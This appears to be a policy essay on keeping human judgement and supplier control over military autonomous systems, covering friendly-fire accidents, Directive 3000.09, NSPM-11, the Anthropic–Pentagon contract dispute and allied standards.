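In its own summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the Navy blamed too little joint training, weak backup among the cruiser's crew and poor cohesion across the group. The *Gettysburg* and the carrier had been apart for nearly 60 per cent of their time under way. Equipment also contributed, and the Navy later spent $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis.

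Patriot's software mislabelled the Tornado and the crew trusted the label, while the crew of the *Gettysburg* misjudged contacts marked unknown on the display. In both accidents, the display did not show friendly aircraft as friendly, and the people deciding did not know how little of the air picture they had. A command system of any design could help by showing the state of its inputs. If the frigate's link to the patrol aircraft has been down for twenty minutes, "unknown" should appear beside a warning that friendly aircraft may be missing from the map.

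Better connections between systems would also have helped. The Defense Science Board found in 2005 that Patriot, Aegis and radar aircraft did not reliably share or match their tracks, although people tended to assume they did. This is a strong safety argument for interoperability, if operators learn quickly when a connection fails.

### How often such failures happen

Patriot's failure rate depends heavily on the denominator. Hawley counts two losses of friendly aircraft in 11 engagements, or 18 per cent. Over 41,000 sorties, the same two losses are about one in 20,500. The first figure is more useful to a commander deciding how far to trust a launch recommendation, and the second to a pilot judging the risk of a flight. Neither figure predicts the rate in a war with fewer friendly aircraft or more missiles.

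There is not enough data to calculate a reliable failure rate for the drone boats. BlackSea was building dozens a month in 2025, but a rate would require the number of tests, the hours at sea and the software version on each boat. Anduril says that its engineers run thousands of tests a year and that "we do fail … a lot". Even thousands of easy tests could reveal little about a difficult task, such as launching 30 boats together.

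Accident collections have the same gap. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1561* records the June capsizing, but a harmless runaway that no journalist heard about would probably have no entry. Unusual accidents also attract attention. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) described the July crash as apparently the first high-profile accident of its kind. So nobody can use these cases to rank Anduril against L3Harris, or open systems against closed ones.

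A navy could collect better data itself by logging every tow, launch and mode change, including the uneventful ones. If it completed 300 similar tows without a runaway, it could be about 95 per cent confident that the true runaway rate was below 1 per cent per tow. The count would have to restart after any software update that changed the boats' behaviour.

### Does openness make a system more secure?

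Published interfaces make independent checks easier. A navy can record the messages that cross an interface, send deliberately faulty ones to see what happens, and compare two suppliers' modules on the same test, all without seeing any company's code. It can replace a module that has a serious flaw if it has already tested an alternative.

Openness also adds connections and suppliers. Suppose each application independently has a 1 per cent chance of containing a serious flaw that an attacker finds this year. The chance of at least one such flaw is about 10 per cent with 10 applications (1 − 0.99¹⁰) and about 33 per cent with 40.

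Access control determines how much damage one of those flaws can do. If any application can reach all the data, as Chiulli's memo suggested, a flaw in any one of 40 applications could expose all of it. If each application can reach only the data it needs, a flaw in the weather application exposes only the weather data. An open system therefore needs strict internal limits even more than a small closed one does.

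A single flaw can affect many platforms whether the design is open or proprietary. If Makers A to D all copied the same free code for reading messages, one mistake in it could affect all twelve platforms. Two independently written versions would be less likely to fail together, but the navy would have to pay for and test both. A proprietary product can create the same risk. The U.S. Army chose a common data layer for both its test divisions, so a flaw in that layer could affect both. Two separate designs might have limited the flaw to one division, but the Army would then have had more than one layer to repair.

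Closed systems give attackers less to study and often have fewer outside connections, and their owner can repair every part at once. But secrecy does not remove flaws, and a capable intelligence service may obtain the code anyway. The buyer may then know less about the system than an enemy does. Outsiders also have little way to check claims such as Palantir's statement that nobody found vulnerabilities in its platform.

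A buyer can reduce this problem without making the code public. The contract can give independent testers confidential access to the code and let the navy confirm that the frigate carries the version they examined. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, argues for certifying military AI systems before the government awards a contract, so that officials can review design choices and learn where a system is likely to fail. The buyer would then have this evidence while it can still choose another supplier.

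Certification before the award would not cover later updates. The Army scans new software continuously. Major General Patrick Ellis, whose division tests NGC2, told reporters that leaving the security scans until the whole system was complete "would take forever". A navy could certify the basic design once and repeat the relevant tests after each update. Those tests should include mistaken orders as well as hostile code, because scans alone would not have caught the June accident, in which the software accepted a valid command at the wrong time.

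## Rules on human judgement and on supplier control

American rules already require new tests when the software in an armed system changes. The main one is Directive 3000.09, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The 2023 version binds Pentagon officials and military commanders but puts no duties directly on suppliers, so a company must help with a test or review only if its contract or another law requires it.

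### What Directive 3000.09 demands

The directive classifies weapons mainly by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It is called operator-supervised if an operator can step in and stop it before it does unacceptable damage. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only the individual targets or specific target group that an operator has selected. A particular flotilla counts as a specific group, but a type of vessel does not. An officer who told Maker D's aircraft to attack any minelayer it found would therefore be using it as an autonomous weapon.

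With all these weapons, commanders and operators must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The directive does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, American diplomats said in 2016 that this was deliberate, because the right level changes with the circumstances. The standard does not require a person to approve every shot, so the commander on the frigate might exercise judgement in advance by allowing the aircraft to attack for twenty minutes within a ten-kilometre square.

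Such limits matter because the weapon has to complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further instructions from the operator. An aircraft whose link is jammed cannot receive instructions, so it has to break off.

The requirements for displays are easier to test. Trained operators must be able to tell which actions they have to take and which the system will take. The display must clearly show the system's status, and there must be clear procedures for turning functions on and off. The technology and data must also be transparent to "relevant personnel" and auditable by them. The supplier of a proprietary system can meet this requirement without publishing the code, provided it gives those people access.

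Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and look for behaviour that nobody designed. Before it enters service, they must also show that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. A navy that depends on one company for every change would need that company to guarantee how quickly it will make corrections.

Autonomous weapons usually need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before they enter service. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this senior review, as are some operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed ships or uncrewed vehicles against attacking equipment such as missiles. Patriot and Aegis fit that description when they defend against missiles, although both have shot down friendly aircraft. Exempt weapons still need testing. The deputy defence secretary can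 waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need.

The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms. If the boat that capsized its towboat in June 2025 was unarmed, these requirements for displays and controls did not cover it.

### The update due in September 2026

NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. The Pentagon had apparently published no replacement by early December, so the 2023 text remains the public rule. Officials may have finished a new version without releasing it. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex on sensitive issues, so part of the new policy may stay secret.

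The memorandum describes the changes only in general terms. According to the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), the update must ensure that the AI systems the military adopts respect the chain of command, and the Pentagon must review the directive every year. The memorandum does not instruct the Pentagon to raise or lower the required level of human judgement, or to require a person's approval for each strike.

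Congress could require by law that people keep authority over lethal force. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill that would do this, O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in June in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. A Senate panel later approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but its approval does not make them law.

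Software may start to change faster. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that Pentagon guidance on the subject took effect on 8 September. If programmers produce more updates, testers will have more changes to check under the directive.

### One aircraft and two software changes

Suppose Maker D's armed aircraft has its airworthiness certificate and has passed the directive's tests, and the commander on the frigate selects every target. The navy then replaces Maker D's mission autonomy with a rival's. Because the flight software stays the same, much of the airworthiness evidence remains valid. The navy still has to test whether the change has weakened any critical safety feature, and it needs a legal review of the modification. But it doesn't need senior review if the commander still selects the targets.

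The directive exempts a semi-autonomous weapon if it has no mode in which the navy *intends* it to act autonomously. The rival's software might have a mode that selects targets itself but that the navy does not plan to use, and this mode could escape senior review. Officials are supposed to record why a weapon is exempt. A cautious navy would have the supplier remove the mode rather than lock it, since an operator can unlock it by mistake.

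In the second case, the aircraft's software stays the same, but the orchestration layer begins assigning targets. It classifies a contact as the minelayer and sends the contact's number to the aircraft, which attacks as if the commander had chosen the target. The directive defines an operator as a person, so a target selected by software does not count as selected by an operator. The layer and the aircraft together can now select and engage a target without a person, so the combination is an autonomous weapon.

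The second change therefore needs the more demanding review, although it does not alter the aircraft's code. The directive also requires commanders in the field to get specific approval before using or modifying a weapon in a way that falls outside the exemptions, so an officer could not turn on automatic targeting without it just because the search was going slowly.

| Change | Further tests | Senior review |
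|---|---|---|
| New mission autonomy; the commander selects each target | Yes | No |
| New mission autonomy that the navy intends to let select targets | Yes | Yes, except for the exempt defensive uses |
| Orchestration layer ranks contacts; the commander selects one | Yes, if the layer counts as part of the weapon | No |
| Orchestration layer selects targets for the aircraft | Yes | Yes, except for the exempt defensive uses |

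If senior officials have already approved an autonomous weapon, an update needs a new review only when it takes the weapon outside that approval, for example by substantially changing its algorithms, missions, targets or operating conditions. The directive sets no threshold for "substantially". The service that wants the update decides whether to submit it for review, and a working group advises if the service asks. Replacing a mission program completely should usually count as a substantial change, because two programs can pass the same interface tests and still identify boats by very different methods.

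### Who holds the evidence and who answers for the result

At least four organisations hold evidence about the combined system. Maker D has test results for the flight software, and the rival knows how often its mission autonomy misidentifies boats. The orchestration supplier has the rules for merging radar tracks, and the navy has the results of its own trials. The navy has to test the combined system, but it may not be able to see the suppliers' results unless its contracts give it access.

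The directive's rules on operating states show why access matters. An operating state is the system's status at a given moment, such as searching or waiting for approval. If the mission autonomy has five states and the orchestration layer has four, they have 20 combined states and up to 380 changes between them (20 × 19). Adding a fifth state for assigning targets to the orchestration layer raises the totals to 25 states and up to 600 changes. Many of these changes should be impossible, but someone has to demonstrate that they cannot occur.

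The Pentagon's head of operational testing can order tests of each new state. If the possible transitions between states change, the whole system may need testing again. A company that built both modules could list all the combined states from its own records, and the navy would have to make sure the company shared the list. If different suppliers built the two modules, neither has the full list, so the navy or its integrator has to compile it.

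Some failures may not be caused by either module alone. For example, the orchestration layer might merge two tracks, then reuse one of the old track numbers for a fishing boat. If the mission autonomy still has an order to attack the contact with that number, it would attack the fishing boat. Both suppliers could show that their software met its specification, because neither specification covered reused numbers.

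Under the directive, the military would be responsible for this attack. The service must design and test the weapon to minimise unintended attacks, and the people who authorise or direct its use must take appropriate care. The suppliers' responsibility depends on their contracts. The navy could pay one company to take responsibility for the combined behaviour, or it could keep that responsibility itself and require both suppliers to provide logs and engineers after an accident.

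### Whether orchestration software is part of the weapon

Bondar and Mande, writing for CSIS, want the Pentagon to state explicitly that software which selects targets and commands weapons can itself be an autonomous weapon. Their definition would cover any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is inside a munition or directs one. They argue that the directive's test already concerns what a system does, but that people still apply it mainly to drones and missiles.

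In the minelayer case, the office that manages the aircraft would see no change to its software, while the office that manages the orchestration layer might not think that it runs a weapon. The directive's 2023 text excludes systems that "are not weapon systems", so the second office could argue that the directive doesn't apply to its software. But the same text lists finding, tracking and ranking targets among the functions of a semi-autonomous weapon, and an orchestration layer does all three. The directive may therefore already cover the layer, but a sentence saying so clearly would save the two offices from arguing about it.

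Bondar and Mande would also apply the directive to any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill. This goes too far, because it could include a weather forecast that affects the aircraft's route, and three senior officials could not sensibly review every release of a system as broad and as often updated as Delta.

They also cite NSPM-11 in support, reading it as placing accountability at every level of command, but that passage is about privacy and civil liberties. The memorandum's requirement that AI systems adopted by agencies be controllable is better support because it is not limited to munitions.

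Just Security argues for a narrower revision that keeps the existing categories. Under this proposal, the Pentagon would explain how tightly defined a specific target group must be and which category covers AI agents that plan and carry out several steps. The 2023 text partly addresses the first question by excluding general classes of target, but it does not settle what happens when an approved group scatters. The frigate's navy could deal with that by giving each approval an expiry time and limiting it to boats that the sensors have tracked continuously.

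The two proposals overlap, since Just Security also expects that autonomy may come to lie mainly in a network of platforms, which could strain definitions based on a single weapon. The Pentagon could keep its categories and count software that selects a weapon's targets as part of that weapon. This would close the gap in the minelayer case without treating a weather forecast as part of the weapon.

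How much work this rule creates would depend on the design. If target selection is in its own module, the navy can change the map display without reopening the weapon's review, but if a supplier has mixed target selection with the display and the data store, reviewers may have to examine every release. Either an open or a proprietary system could keep the module separate, so buyers should ask for that before development begins.

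### What NSPM-11 requires of suppliers

The White House memorandum requires AI for national security to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Controls around a module, such as a recorder and a stop command, can often make it controllable. Steerability, the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives, may depend on the company that trained the model.

The memorandum also directs agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that American forces depend on. No one may materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Nobody can guarantee that an adversary with a good jammer won't disrupt a system, but agencies can do a lot to prevent interference by suppliers.

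The clause covers what a company is able to do as well as what it has a right to do. If the navy has a working copy on the frigate's computers and the supplier cannot reach it remotely, the supplier has little power to stop the navy using it. Maven is harder to protect because a contractor operates it. A contract can forbid the contractor to withdraw its staff, but the contractor could still withdraw them. The memorandum allows "contractual clauses or other means", so a promise may be enough to comply even if the company is still able to break it.

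An open system makes each supplier easier to replace, but gives officials more suppliers to check. NGC2 has applications from over 60 vendors, and any vendor that can update its software remotely might also be able to disable it. The Pentagon could reduce this risk by requiring every update to go through a government server for approval. Officials would need to approve updates quickly, because a supplier that found a dangerous fault could not repair it until they did.

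A single government office could hold the working copies and approve the updates. The Autonomous Warfare Command is a possible candidate. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported the command's announcement in September.

Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against these policies. They can grant waivers of up to a year and must report each one to the White House within 30 days. But the memorandum gives nobody a right to enforce it in court, so a rival supplier could not sue to have a remote switch removed. It also does not require open interfaces, which the MOSA statute covers.

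### The dispute over Anthropic's limits

A supplier can also limit how its product is used through contract terms. Anthropic, an American AI company, did this with Claude, a language model that US defence and intelligence agencies had used since 2024. Its terms for the Pentagon allowed many military uses but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

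In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would either designate the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

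After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March. The company challenged the government in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws.

On 27 August, the federal district court in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism and had violated one of the procurement laws, though it accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI suppliers. But on 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the other law. The majority held that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

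On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. Until the full court rules otherwise, the appeals judgment leaves the Pentagon's exclusion under the second law in place.

Excluding a supplier's model does not necessarily exclude code written with it. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, government lawyers in the California case said the designation at issue there would not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a military system. They added that the Pentagon could prohibit this separately.

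The government's case begins with accountability, since voters can remove a government that misuses force but not a company's executives. Commanders also need to know before an operation whether they may use a tool. The directive allows some autonomous defences without senior review, so a broad contractual ban on lethal autonomous warfare might rule out a use that military rules permit. The officers on the frigate should not have to ask a supplier's lawyers whether the ban covers defending Maker B's boats against a swarm.

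The government first argued that Anthropic had a back door into its model after delivery, then retreated from that claim, and the California court found it undisputed that the company had no such access. The government still argued that it could not trust Anthropic to ensure the integrity of its models. A supplier does shape a model before delivering it, and the buyer cannot fully inspect the result. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so this technical problem applies to Anthropic's competitors too.

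Anthropic defended its limits on two grounds. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. This is partly a technical claim, which tests could support or refute, and makers of other equipment also state the conditions in which their products are safe to use. Anthropic also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. On this view, "lawful" is too weak a standard until the law is updated, and a supplier's refusal can prevent some misuse before then.

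However, supplier limits are a weak check. A company that cannot see how a customer uses its model may never learn of a violation. Hegseth also told Anthropic that other vendors had not raised such concerns. A company could also refuse for worse reasons, such as pressure from investors or a foreign government.

The timing of a supplier's limits matters a great deal. A government can plan around a limit written into the contract it signs, or buy from someone else. If a supplier announced a new limit halfway through the search for the minelayer, the navy could do neither. Anthropic's two limits had been in its terms for the Pentagon throughout, and Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

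But leaving a supplier takes time. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the Pentagon still wanted to use Claude for up to six months after declaring it a risk. If officials could replace a model in a week, the government would have less to fear from a supplier's refusal, and the supplier could refuse with less risk of disrupting an operation. Both sides therefore have a good reason to want a replaceable model behind a standard interface.

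### What allies can control

NSPM-11 protects systems that American forces depend on, and the US government has to approve changes to them. The memorandum does not protect allies that buy the same products. Poland, which is buying Maven, will need its own agreement on what happens if Palantir or the US government wants to change or withdraw the software.

The ally may also depend on companies it has no contract with. Pentagon users reached Claude through other companies' platforms, and an ally's command system could also contain a model from a third firm. If Washington excluded that firm, the main supplier might remove the model from its product everywhere to avoid maintaining two versions. The ally would then have to repeat its tests because of a decision it had no part in.

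An ally could adopt NSPM-11's clause, naming its own government instead of the US government. But two governments cannot both have the final say over one shared installation, so the ally would need a separate one that it could run without American help.

Ukraine's experience with Starlink shows that dependence on a foreign supplier can be a military reason to refuse a company's product. If the American government owned the orchestration layer, as Bondar and Mande propose, the United States would depend less on companies, but allies using the software would depend on the American government. A standard that several countries govern together, like NATO's for control stations, would give allies more say.

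### Judgement or control

Britain and the United States use similar but not identical language. British policy calls for "meaningful human control" through human involvement that suits the context, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. A more detailed British rule from November 2024 requires "appropriate human oversight". NATO's principles refer to appropriate judgement and care, with clear human responsibility. In September 2025, 42 states, not including Australia, supported "meaningful human control" in a joint statement at international talks on autonomous weapons.

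The difference between judgement and control could matter when a link fails. Suppose the commander on the frigate approves a twenty-minute attack window, and jamming cuts off the aircraft after two minutes. The commander exercised judgement when setting the window but cannot control the aircraft for the remaining eighteen minutes. The American wording could allow the aircraft to continue within its limits. A rule requiring meaningful human control might not allow this, although Just Security considers that term equally ambiguous. Under the British wording, whether the aircraft could continue would depend on whether the earlier approval was enough human involvement for that situation.

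International negotiations have not resolved the ambiguity. Government experts have met since 2016, and the United Nations had hoped for a binding treaty by 2026, but states still disagree about what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon.

Allied forces with different national rules can still work together if their software can apply each set of rules. Maker D's aircraft might need one setting under an American commander and a stricter one under a British commander. The setting would have to change when control passed between them, and both commanders would need to see which rule was in force. NATO's five levels of control do not cover such settings.

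### What rules cannot show about practice

A rule can require a review without giving the public any way to tell whether it took place. After the 2023 directive came into force, Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had undergone or would undergo senior review (DefenseScoop, 2023). Just Security found neither reports that the United States had fielded offensive, fully autonomous weapons nor an official statement ruling it out. The directive permits such weapons if senior officials approve them, so its text does not show whether any have been fielded.

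Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the directive showed the Pentagon was serious about having policies and procedures, but called it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. The Pentagon's secrecy makes that criticism hard to assess, because outsiders can't tell whether reviewers have stopped dangerous weapons or approved everything they received.

Outsiders can struggle to tell how a force used a weapon. A 2021 United Nations report described possible use of autonomous weapons in Libya, including the Turkish Kargu-2 drone. Some analysts concluded that the drones had attacked without a link to an operator, but the manufacturer disputed this and maintains that a person fully carries out the drone's precision strikes. Investigators cannot tell which account is true from the drone's technical abilities alone. They would need the orders given, the drone's settings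 and a record of its link to an operator.

Rules about displays and training have a similar limit. A course certificate doesn't show whether an officer on the frigate would notice a wrong target label in the thirty seconds before an attack. Only a realistic exercise can show that, so the navy could include the wrong-label test described earlier in each exercise and keep the results. The Pentagon could similarly publish how many senior reviews it completed each year, how many systems it rejected, and how often the deputy secretary waived the process, without naming any weapon.
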